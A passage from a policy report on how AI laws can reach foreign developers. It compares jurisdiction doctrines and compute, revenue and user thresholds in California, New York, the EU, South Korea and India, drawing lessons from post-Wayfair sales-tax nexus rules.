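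### Registration as consent

A company can also agree to a court's power in advance. Robert Mallory, a former railway worker living in Virginia, sued Norfolk Southern in Pennsylvania, although the railway was then a Virginia company. Pennsylvania law requires out-of-state companies that register to do business there to accept lawsuits on any subject. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) explains that five justices held that this did not violate due process, because a 1917 precedent had allowed it.

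Mallory's victory may not last. Ballotpedia's *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co* quotes Alito's concern about "lawsuits with no real connection to the State", which he thought the dormant Commerce Clause might forbid. *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, counts five justices who disapproved of the Pennsylvania statute on federalism grounds, with Alito relying on the Commerce Clause and the four dissenters on due process. After further rulings in Pennsylvania, Norfolk Southern asked the U.S. Supreme Court in April 2026 to take the case again, according to the docket for *Norfolk Southern Railway Company v. Robert Willmore Mallory* (2026).

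A registration duty in an AI law can't by itself give a court jurisdiction over a developer that ignores it. Norfolk Southern had track, rail yards and repair shops in Pennsylvania, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court OKs state's corporate consent-to-jurisdiction law*, and it had registered there. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it had given up its objection to being sued there "by choosing to register", SCOTUSblog reports. A developer in Seoul that never registers has made no such choice, so if Vermont sued it for failing to register, the court would still have to decide whether it had minimum contacts with the state.

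The same difficulty arises if a law makes the developer appoint a local agent to receive legal papers. The state could write the appointment into the statute, as Illinois did when it made its own Secretary of State the agent for mail-order sellers, but this would only settle where to deliver the papers. The state could also declare that having 50,000 users in Vermont counts as consent to jurisdiction. Congress used similar wording in its terrorism law, but *Fuld* left the consent theory undecided, so a state would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

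A registration duty such as New York's can still help with developers that do comply, because it gives the regulator someone to contact (see below). If the registration form includes consent to lawsuits under the AI law, the developer will find it hard to contest jurisdiction later. The drafter should limit that consent to claims about services offered in the state, which would avoid most of Alito's objection. Berman dislikes consent as a basis for jurisdiction altogether, because a state can require it as a condition of doing business there, even for disputes unrelated to the state.

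### When one country regulates conduct in another

A legislature in Brazil or South Korea must satisfy its own constitution and international law, but not *International Shoe* or *Fuld*. Territory is the most secure basis for jurisdiction under international law. A country may regulate what happens inside its borders, and a chatbot conversation arguably happens partly where the user types and reads. That basis supports rules about how the chatbot treats local users, but it is less clearly enough for rules about training in another country.

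International lawyers often begin with the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship in international waters, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided that international law did not forbid the prosecution. The judges divided evenly, and the president cast the deciding vote. The court reasoned partly that the collision had taken effect on the Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. It gave countries wide discretion to apply their laws to conduct abroad unless a specific rule prohibited it.

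Many lawyers now think a country needs more than the absence of a prohibition to regulate conduct abroad. Under the Restatement, for example, it needs a genuine connection to what it regulates. Substantial harm inside the country can provide that connection under the effects doctrine, which grew out of American competition cases. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), a federal appeals court applied American law to a Canadian company that had joined a cartel in Switzerland, on the ground that the cartel's members had intended to restrict imports into the United States and had succeeded.

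The effects doctrine could cover a developer that falls below a nexus threshold, for example if someone abroad used its model to attack a local hospital. The doctrine is harder to apply before any harm has occurred, so a legislature that wants developers to test for dangerous abilities should explain why serious harm within its borders is foreseeable. For a popular chatbot, the legislature can also cite more ordinary harms that local users have already suffered.

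Foreign companies often object that their conduct was lawful at home. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law permitted the conduct American plaintiffs were suing them over. The Supreme Court found no conflict that prevented it from applying American law, because British law did not require that conduct. By the same reasoning, a Korean developer could not refuse to publish a safety report required by American law merely because Korea did not require one. Its objection would be stronger if Korean law required it to keep part of the report secret.

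### Reaching foreign firms without Wayfair

*Wayfair* is a ruling on the U.S. Constitution, so it doesn't bind other countries, and neither did *Quill*. A foreign court may still find Kennedy's reasoning in *Wayfair* persuasive. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026), an article on financial surveillance, lists effects, nationality and market access as established doctrines for extending law abroad. Under the market access doctrine, a company must obey a country's law in order to sell there.

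The European Union used such approaches long before 2018. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment (1988), the European Court of Justice applied competition law to producers outside the Community that had coordinated the prices they charged customers inside it. The court relied on the fact that the producers had carried out their arrangement within the Community, so it did not need to decide whether effects there would be enough on their own. Since 2003 the Union has also required foreign companies that sell downloads and other electronic services to European consumers to charge value added tax, even if they have no office in Europe. The United States reached a comparable position for remote sellers in 2018, with *Wayfair*.

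Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, covers a company outside the Union that offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behavior in the Union. Under the law's preamble, a website's mere accessibility does not prove an intention to serve Europeans, but taking orders in a European language or currency may help to show it. American courts similarly look for purposeful conduct. But the GDPR sets no minimum number of users for a foreign company, and it covers free services, which *Wayfair* did not address.

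South Korea's AI law covers conduct abroad that affects its domestic market or users. The EU AI Act goes further than a test based on local customers, because it can cover a foreign company when people in the Union use its system's output, although the preamble refers to output intended for use there. A Korean firm that ranks job applicants on its own computers and sends the results to an employer in Lyon could therefore come under the Act, even if nobody in France uses its software.

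## Choosing what to count: users, revenue or computing power

South Dakota counted sales because it was collecting a sales tax. A legislature writing an AI law has more options. Existing laws count the computing power used to train a model, the developer's worldwide revenue, or the people who use its service, and the EU AI Act covers some foreign developers without any numerical threshold. Most of these measures identify large or capable developers better than they show that a developer has strong ties to the jurisdiction.

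### Computing power and revenue in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses two size thresholds, the first of which applies to the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 290 days to reach 10^26.

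A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it has not released anything. It must publish a short report with each new one it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

The second threshold is the company's revenue. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The total includes the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A thirty-person laboratory inside a supermarket chain could therefore have these duties when an independent startup with a stronger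 model but no revenue would not.

Neither threshold measures a developer's link to California. SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers in the state, so it may apply outside it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A Toronto company with no Californian customers fits the definition if it trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. California courts probably wouldn't apply the law to that company, because they presume that the state's statutes don't govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended them to. The drafters could have avoided the question by adding a sentence about which models the law covers.

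### New York's link to the state

New York's RAISE Act contains such a sentence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act has the same thresholds as SB 53, but it applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help protect the law from a Commerce Clause challenge.

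The clause should help, because it attaches the duties to models that have some link to New York, but it sets no minimum. The act's text, published by the New York State Senate, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a single customer in Buffalo may be enough. The act does not define "operating", so Perault and Ramaswamy's objection to the earlier version, which used the same words, is still partly valid for open-weight models that strangers run in New York.

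Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the act. A company that makes small changes to an open-weight model probably isn't one either, because the definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used", even though the model's own total includes the original training.

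Large frontier developers must register with New York State. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the registration website opened on November 10, 2026, with a deadline of January 1. Each company must give its addresses, three contacts and, if it is privately held, the names of anyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. It also pays a share of the new office's costs. A company that fails to register risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. On November 17, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

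Neither the law nor the state's announcement names the companies it covers, so each developer has to decide whether the law applies to it. Morrison Foerster notes that the office must publish a list of the developers that register. Outsiders can see when a well-known company is missing from the list, but they will have trouble proving that it belongs there, because developers usually keep secret how much computing power they use for training.

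The revenue threshold affects enforcement. Frontier developers of every size must report critical incidents, but the clause that lets New York's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, refers only to large frontier developers. A developer with no revenue could publish one of the world's strongest open-weight models, fail to report a critical incident, and fall outside that clause.

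### The case for counting computing power, and its limits

Computing power has advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and more of it has usually produced a more capable model. It also applies to models that the public has not used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and then evaluating those models. It also says that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

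Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how much such a filter can miss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cited a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, which both states also count, so the models' totals are not below the threshold because that training was left out.

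The word "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov noted in the same thread that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer. But many of its duties apply only to frontier models, so it could release a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without publishing the report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model. A more efficient rival that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under either state's law, even if its models were just as capable.

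Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion. He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. The incident might not have qualified anyway, since most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic damage.

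Since June, Anthropic has recommended a training threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers' models. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving. The threshold would also spare small laboratories, as long as the law kept a separate revenue threshold.

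Other researchers have worried that compute thresholds will catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders may have overestimated how many models had passed 10^26, though one company's figures are weak evidence about other companies' models.

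Both problems can get worse at once. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, including companies whose models are unremarkable. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given ability. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 could be matched with 5 × 10^25 in 2028. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the efficient models, while lowering it would bring in more ordinary ones. Lowering it seems better if the duty is to publish a short report, but would be harder to justify if the duty is to undergo an expensive outside audit.

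Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that catches any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, according to their median forecast. But a developer could not be sure whether the law would cover its next model, because that would depend on its competitors' training runs. The threshold would still miss a capable model that took very little computing power to train.

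California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to decide this, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A computing power threshold gives developers good advance notice, but outsiders can't easily check it because laboratories generally keep their totals secret to protect their competitive position. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high.

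In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an alternative: laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, so a statute that relied on it alone could miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Pachocki proposed limits for laboratories to adopt themselves, and a regulator would also need a way to check the measurements.

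None of these technical improvements would help with nexus, since they say nothing about where a developer does business.

### What revenue shows about a developer

A statute can use worldwide revenue as a size threshold, revenue from local sales as a nexus threshold, or both.

Courts and tax officials already know how to work with revenue. Companies keep invoices and card records, and the larger ones usually have auditors. A regulator can ask for these records without learning how the company trains its models. But the previous year's revenue can understate the size of a fast-growing business. A frontier developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not be "large" under the California and New York laws until January 2028.

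Revenue is also a poor measure of how capable a model is or how many people use it. A company funded by investors can give its chatbot away for two years, while a developer of simple scheduling software could easily pass a sales threshold with a model that poses almost no risk. Revenue therefore suits consumer duties, such as telling local customers that they are talking to a machine, much better than duties about catastrophic risk.

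### Whose users count?

A separate California law, SB 942, applies to any company whose generative AI system has more than one million monthly visitors or users and is "publicly accessible" within California. The company must provide a free tool for detecting images, video and audio made with AI, and must mark those its own system produces.

The wording does not require the million users to be in California. A Toronto company with a million users in India and fifty in San Francisco appears to be covered, but a company with 900,000 users, all in California, is not. The million therefore measures the company's size, and the link with California is that people there can access the service. The Vermont Supreme Court's caution about mere access in *Meta* suggests that this is weak support for nexus. "One million monthly users, including at least 50,000 in California" would have been safer.

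The European Union counts only its own users under the Digital Services Act, a law on online services. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of the population, can be placed in the law's strictest tier. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in that tier as a search engine, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must meet the extra duties by January 2027, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, children and users' mental health.

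ChatGPT was far above the threshold. OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the six months ending March 31, according to Search Engine Journal, but this figure covers only ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and that it remains unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to its search service.

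A chatbot with 60 million European users and no web search might not fall under the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms and search engines. A legislature that counts users therefore has to define the service carefully. An AI law could avoid this problem by counting everyone who sends a request to the model, whatever the request is for.

The Digital Services Act covers foreign services with fewer than 45 million users in the Union if they have a "substantial connection" to it, which they can have by targeting one of its countries or by having many users there relative to its population. The 45 million figure is a count of local users, like a nexus threshold, but it is used to reserve the most expensive duties for the biggest services, not to decide whether the law applies to a foreign company.

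User numbers are the best of these measures for a free chatbot, but they are much less useful when a business uses a model to make decisions about other people. If a bank scores 200,000 loan applications with a foreign company's model, the developer has one customer and perhaps a few dozen users, but the model's mistakes could affect every applicant.

### India's precedent for taxing by user numbers

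Tax law has a precedent for a nexus threshold based on users. In 2018 India adopted a "significant economic presence" test for taxing foreign companies' profits, which a company could meet without an office in the country. Under rules issued in 2021, a company met the test if it received more than 20 million rupees (then about $270,000) in a year from transactions with people in India, including downloads of data or software. It also met the test if it systematically and continuously sought business from, or interacted with, at least 300,000 users there.

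The user test goes further than *Wayfair*, which involved only paying customers. A free chatbot with 400,000 regular Indian users could have a significant economic presence without selling anything. But India would tax only the income attributable to that presence, so a company that earned nothing from those users might owe nothing.

Tax treaties limit the test much more. India has treaties with more than ninety countries, including the United States. They generally let India tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" in India, such as an office, a factory or an agent who regularly makes contracts for it. Indian law lets a company rely on the treaty when its terms are more favorable to the company. An American chatbot company with 10 million Indian users but no permanent establishment in India can therefore usually avoid the tax. As a result,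 the test matters mainly for companies from countries without a treaty.

This treaty requirement is a version of the physical presence test that *Wayfair* abolished, and India cannot remove it alone because each treaty partner would have to agree. The treaties would not prevent India from using 300,000 users as the threshold in an AI law, because a safety duty is not a tax on profits. India's precedent shows that a legislature can treat users as a sufficient link even when they pay nothing, but not that other countries will accept the idea, since most large foreign companies are covered by the treaties and haven't had to test it.

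### The European rule with no minimum

Under the EU AI Act, a foreign developer has duties if it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. This includes supplying a model for use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so a two-person company in Toronto with one business customer in Tallinn may have to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

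Developers cannot easily escape this rule by staying small or charging nothing. Their link to Europe is also easy to understand, since they chose to supply the model there. But a small company may have to pay for legal advice before it can accept its first European customer. The Act eases this burden for open-weight developers by exempting them from some documentation duties if they release their models under a free license and do not charge for them.

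That exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whose providers have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, abilities, types of input and output, and number of registered users.

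Under one of those criteria, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market because of its reach if the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. It does not presume systemic risk from this number alone. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations had 12,000 such users, the Commission could rely on the model's reach, but would still have to decide whether its abilities or impact matched those of the strongest models.

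Counting businesses makes sense for a model that other companies build into their products, because 10,000 businesses might serve millions of people. But the count is misleading when customers differ greatly in size. A model would meet the presumption if 10,000 village bakeries used it to write menus, but not if five national banks used it to decide on loans.

The table shows what each rule does. California and New York share the two thresholds in the first two rows.

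| Rule | What it counts | Where | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, 10^26 operations | Training compute | Anywhere | Size |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, $500 million | Revenue, including affiliates' | Anywhere | Size |
| RAISE Act, scope clause | Nothing; one model in the state may be enough | New York | Nexus |
| SB 942, one million a month | Visitors or users | Apparently anywhere | Size |
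| SB 942, public access | Nothing | California | Nexus |
| EU AI Act, market rule | Nothing | EU | Nexus |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | Training compute | Anywhere | Size |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 business users | EU | Helps identify models for extra duties |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | EU | Size, though measured locally |
| India's tax test | 300,000 users or 20 million rupees | India | Nexus |

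Only India's tax test is a nexus threshold like South Dakota's. The American and European laws in the table either establish the local link without a number or require no such link, and they use their numbers for other purposes.

### Four developers under the same rules

The choice of measure can reverse which companies a law covers. For example, four hypothetical companies might all be in Toronto, with no office, staff or subsidiary elsewhere.

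- The app maker trained a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 operations. The chatbot can also draw pictures. It has 5 million monthly users and earns $60 million a year, including $3 million from California, $12 million from South Korea and $8 million from the EU.
- The bank supplier sells a small model that scores loan applications. Its only customer is a bank, which pays $2 million a year and uses the model on 200,000 applicants. For each rule, assume that the bank is in the place that made the rule.
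- The open-weight publisher trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posted it online for free. It lives on investors' money and has no revenue.
- The internal laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and lets no outsider use it. The model helps to manage the parent company's investments. The group earns $600 million a year, none of it from customers in California, South Korea or the EU.

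Suppose California also had a law like South Dakota's, covering any developer with more than $100,000 of annual sales in California. The row for South Korea covers only the country's requirement to appoint a local representative.

| Rule | App maker | Bank supplier | Open-weight publisher | Internal laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented California sales test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes, for the basic duties | Yes on its wording, as a large developer |
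| SB 942 | Yes | No | Unclear, since nobody can count its users | No |
| South Korea (1 trillion won in revenue, 10 billion won from AI services, or one million daily local users) | Yes | No | No, unless someone can show enough users | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with systemic-risk duties | Yes, because credit scoring is a high-risk use | Probably, with systemic-risk duties | No |

The sales test covers the two companies with the weaker models but not the two with the strongest, and SB 53 does the opposite. A legislature worried about unfair loan decisions would choose the sales test, but that test would do almost nothing about the risk of AI helping people with biological weapons.

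Small changes in the facts can alter the result. If the app maker stopped charging and relied on investors' money, the sales test and South Korea's rule would no longer apply to it, but SB 942 would. If the open-weight publisher had used only 9 × 10^25 operations to train its model, SB 53 would not apply, even if the model could do the same things. The EU's systemic-risk presumption would still cover it.

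The internal laboratory is the hardest case. It meets both of SB 53's size thresholds, and the law includes duties for internal use, but the laboratory has no connection to California. New York's scope clause would exclude it unless it trained or ran the model partly in New York. A state that wanted to cover it would have to rely on the harm the model might do there, because the laboratory has no local users or sales to count.

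The open-weight publisher is an easier case. A state could cover any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train and that its developer offers to people in the state, whether or not they pay. Offering the files to everyone is weaker evidence of a link to the state than selling subscriptions there, but the developer does choose to make that offer. The state could strengthen its case by covering only developers that also license the model to local businesses or give them technical support. The publisher could then avoid the law by refusing to deal with anyone in the state, though its files would remain available there.

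## Setting the number and writing the counting rules

Once a legislature has decided what to count, it has to set a threshold and tell companies how to count toward it. American states have been doing this for remote sellers since *Wayfair*, and many have already had to correct their first attempt.

### How the states used their new power

New York announced that its rule for remote sellers applied from June 21, 2018, the day *Wayfair* was decided, and Maine and Vermont began applying theirs less than two weeks later. By June 2021 all 45 states with a statewide sales tax had adopted economic nexus, according to GAO's *Remote Sales Tax* (2022). Missouri's rule was the last to take effect, in January 2023.

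Most states copied South Dakota's threshold of $100,000 in annual sales. In September 2022, 40 states used it, and 22 of those also covered any seller with 200 transactions. Alabama and Mississippi chose $250,000. California, Texas and New York chose $500,000, and New York also required 100 transactions. *The Disproportionate Sales Tax Compliance Burden on Small- and Medium-Sized Online Businesses* (Kim, 2020) found that few states had adjusted the figure for their population or economy. States seem to have copied the $100,000 figure mainly to avoid lawsuits, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is the right amount.

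States also applied the same number differently. Some counted all sales, while others counted only retail or taxable sales. Illinois applied its rule to sellers that reached $100,000, and Indiana only to those that exceeded it.

### Why states are dropping the transaction count

South Dakota dropped its alternative test of 200 transactions on July 1, 2023, according to the South Dakota Department of Revenue's *2023 legislative updates* (2023). The department had requested the bill that ended it, the South Dakota Legislature's *Amendment 30A* (2023) shows. Governor Kristi Noem called the test "a bureaucratic requirement affecting very few small businesses", Wipfli's *Hot SALT news roundup* (2023) reports. Dakota Free Press' *SB 30* (2023) gave the example of a Florida company that sells ice-fishing mittens to 200 South Dakotans and has to collect tax on only $20,000 of sales. At the state's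 current rate of 4.2 percent, that would bring in $840 a year.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which advises state lawmakers, wants every state to stop counting transactions. Its *State and Local Tax Considerations for Marketplace Facilitator Tax Collection Requirements* (2023) says the count burdens small sellers and makes tax departments process returns that bring in almost nothing. Kentucky dropped its count on August 1, 2026, according to the Multistate Tax Commission's *Nexus Program Director's Update* (2026). *Kentucky to remove economic nexus transaction threshold, tax data brokering services* (Cole, 2026) lists the states that still have one. Fourteen use 200 transactions as an alternative to a revenue test, and Connecticut requires both 200 transactions and $100,000 in sales.

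The two thresholds in South Dakota's test were equivalent only for a seller whose average order was $500. An AI law that covers developers who meet either a revenue or a user threshold could have a similar mismatch. If the thresholds were $100,000 in revenue or 200 users, the law would cover a free chatbot almost as soon as it launched.

### What the rules raised and what they cost

GAO estimated that states collected about $30 billion in taxes on remote sales in 2021, including $16 billion through online marketplaces. The total may overstate the revenue added by *Wayfair*, because some states could not separate marketplaces' own sales from those of outside sellers, and some of those sellers may have had a physical presence in the state.

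Complying was expensive for some small businesses. Kim describes a New York company with 21 employees that sold $5.4 million of recycled yarn to customers in 34 states. It expected to spend $25,000 in 2019 to collect $90,000 of tax, or about 28 cents for every dollar, and it had to buy software and hire a part-time chief financial officer. One business told GAO that it spent $1,500 a month to send in less than $500 of tax. Another, with about $40 million in receipts, had to file at least 350 amended returns after a programming error, which cost it almost $250,000 beyond the tax. GAO interviewed only 14 businesses, chosen to show a range of views, so these costs can't be taken as typical. But they show that Kennedy was too hopeful about cheap software, at least in the first few years.

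Many sellers did not comply at all. A researcher at a private firm told GAO that the vast majority of remote sellers were breaking the rules in August 2021. The Tax Foundation's *Marketplace Facilitator Laws* (2023) also found relatively low compliance, with some businesses making extraordinary efforts and others almost none. In 2026, Illinois was still trying to get sellers to comply, offering to waive penalties and interest on unpaid tax from as far back as January 2021.

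Kim suggests that states exempt sellers whose total American sales are below a figure between $1 million and $10 million, and also raise the in-state threshold. The yarn company would have been exempt with a $6 million cutoff but not with a $5 million one. An AI law can likewise pair its nexus threshold with a size threshold. It should also use the same definitions as other states' laws, since much of the sellers' expense came from tracking dozens of different rules.

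### Making someone else carry the duty

States avoided some of this expense by making marketplaces collect the tax for their sellers. In Kim's example, a seller has $8,000 of sales in Arkansas, all through one online platform. The seller is below the state's threshold, but the platform must collect tax on those sales if its own total is high enough. By June 2021 every state with a sales tax had such a law except Oklahoma, which let marketplaces report sales instead of collecting the tax. In the 13 states that gave GAO figures, the average return from a marketplace brought in $4.9 million in 2021, compared with $50,000 for sellers in general.

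A marketplace can collect the tax because it handles the customer's money. NCSL warns that a company with no connection to the payment cannot collect it. According to Kim, 24 states in 2020 limited the duty to collect to companies that list a product and take payment for it, but 15 had broader definitions that might cover an advertising agency or a provider of network equipment.

An app store is in a similar position when people buy a chatbot subscription through it. It takes the payment, usually knows the customer's country, and can refuse to list an app. A legislature could require the store to check that a developer has registered and published its safety report, and to tell the regulator how many local customers the app has. But the store could not run the safety tests for the developer, because it has the app and not the model behind it. It also has no part when someone opens the chatbot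 in a browser.

Some cloud companies sell access to other developers' models, bill the customers, and can withdraw a model from sale. They could make the same checks as an app store and report serious incidents they learn about. A cloud company that only rents out computers may not know which model a customer is running. If the law made it responsible for that model, it might have to inspect its customers' work to protect itself.

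Companies that build products on someone else's model are well placed to warn users and handle complaints. But giving them the developer's other duties would lose the main advantage of marketplace laws, which is that one company, such as Amazon, can collect tax for thousands of small sellers. Thousands of small companies might build on one developer's model, and each would have to report on a model it did not make.

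Marketplaces depend on sellers to describe their products correctly. Most states excuse a marketplace that collects too little tax because a seller gave it wrong information. An AI law should likewise protect an app store that reasonably relied on a developer's statement, and penalize the developer if the statement was false.

### Scaling the number to the population

South Dakota has about 900,000 people, so its $100,000 threshold is about 11 cents per resident. At that rate, the threshold would be roughly $6 million for a country of 52 million people and about $4.3 million for California, which has 39 million. California's actual threshold is $500,000, or just over one cent per resident.

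Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, used a similar calculation against New Jersey. He argued that the size of the state's economy justified a $1.2 million threshold, according to Tax Notes' *Beyond Wayfair* (2018), but New Jersey kept $100,000. A tax lawyer, William Mahaffey, suggested that a seller with $100,000 of sales in California could claim it had not really taken advantage of that market. This seems a weak argument about nexus, because Kennedy looked at how much business the seller had done, and $100,000 of furniture is the same amount of business in a large state as in a small one.

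Scaling is more useful for keeping pointless cases away from the regulator. The tax scholar David Gamage thought California would lose little revenue with a higher threshold and would waste less effort on enforcement. A regulator for 52 million people would probably also have more important work than reading reports from a developer that earns $100,000 a year in its jurisdiction.

User thresholds differ enormously as shares of population:

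| Threshold | Period | Whose users count? | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1 million | Daily | Local | 1.9% of 52 million |
| Digital Services Act, 45 million | Monthly | Local | 10% of 450 million |
| India's tax test, 300,000 | Neither daily nor monthly | Local | 0.02% of 1.45 billion |
| California's SB 942, 1 million | Monthly | Apparently anyone's | 2.6% of 39 million, if all were Californians |

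The Korean threshold is higher than it looks because it counts daily users. If a quarter of a chatbot's monthly users open it on a given day, a chatbot with one million daily users has four million monthly users, or nearly 8 percent of the country's population. In Vermont, a threshold of 50,000 monthly users would be about the same share of the state's population.

No single percentage works everywhere. India's percentage would give Vermont a threshold of about 130 users, while the European percentage would give India a threshold of 145 million. A drafter could start from 1 percent of the population and add limits, such as never fewer than 20,000 users or more than one million. The lower limit would keep small states' laws from covering developers with very few users there, and the upper limit would ensure that a large country's law still covers a service with several million users.

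### Deciding what counts as local revenue

Even a developer that knows where its customers live may not know how much of its revenue comes from AI. If a company charges $30 a month for office software with a built-in chatbot, it could attribute the whole $30 to AI, or $2, or nothing. States disagreed similarly about whether to count all sales or only taxable ones, and NCSL's task force could not settle it. But members of the Streamlined Agreement were moving toward gross sales because those are easier to calculate. An AI law could count the full price of any product that includes the developer's model. That would cover some companies for which AI is a minor feature, so the expensive duties should also depend on a test of the model itself.

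If the law ignores affiliates, a developer can avoid it by selling through four subsidiaries that each stay below the threshold. Counting everything the affiliates sell would repeat SB 53's problem, where a supermarket's grocery sales count towards the threshold for its AI laboratory. The law should add to the developer's own revenue only the affiliates' local revenue from products that include the developer's models.

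Exchange rates can push a developer over a threshold without any change in its business. Suppose the threshold is 10 billion won and a developer earns $7 million from local customers who pay in dollars. That is 9.1 billion won at 1,300 to the dollar, but 10.5 billion at 1,500. Using an average rate for the whole year reduces the problem, and the statute should specify who publishes that rate. Inflation also lowers a fixed threshold in real terms, so the rule gradually covers smaller businesses. South Dakota's threshold has been $100,000 since 2016, while consumer prices have risen by more than a third.

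### Deciding who counts as a user

A law that counts only paying users leaves out free chatbots. A law that counts visitors, as SB 942 does, includes people who open the page and leave. Counting people who send the model at least one request in a month avoids both problems. It still misses people who only read an AI summary above their search results, so a legislature that wants to include them would have to count them separately.

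People also use models through other companies' products. A travel app with 600,000 local users might send all their questions to a foreign developer's model through one business account, so the developer sees one customer. Similarly, some states count marketplace sales toward the seller's own threshold, while others leave them out. If an AI law doesn't count such users, a developer that sells only to businesses might never reach the threshold. Counting them requires the travel company to tell the developer how many it has. A US state should be more careful here than a country, because *Nicastro* may protect a developer that reaches the state only through its business customers.

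One person may have a phone, a laptop and a work account, and be counted as three users. A family of four may share one account. Automated programs can add thousands of accounts that belong to nobody. A developer could remove most of these counting errors by checking everyone's identity, but that would seriously reduce people's privacy just to count them. The law should require a reasonable estimate from information the developer already has.

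The same standard can deal with users whose location is hidden by a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer in one country appear to be in another. A billing address or a phone's country setting may reveal the true location. A developer without such evidence should be able to rely on the apparent location. The count will then miss some local users and include some foreign ones, and these errors may not cancel out in a country where many people use VPNs to avoid censorship.

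### When duties begin and end

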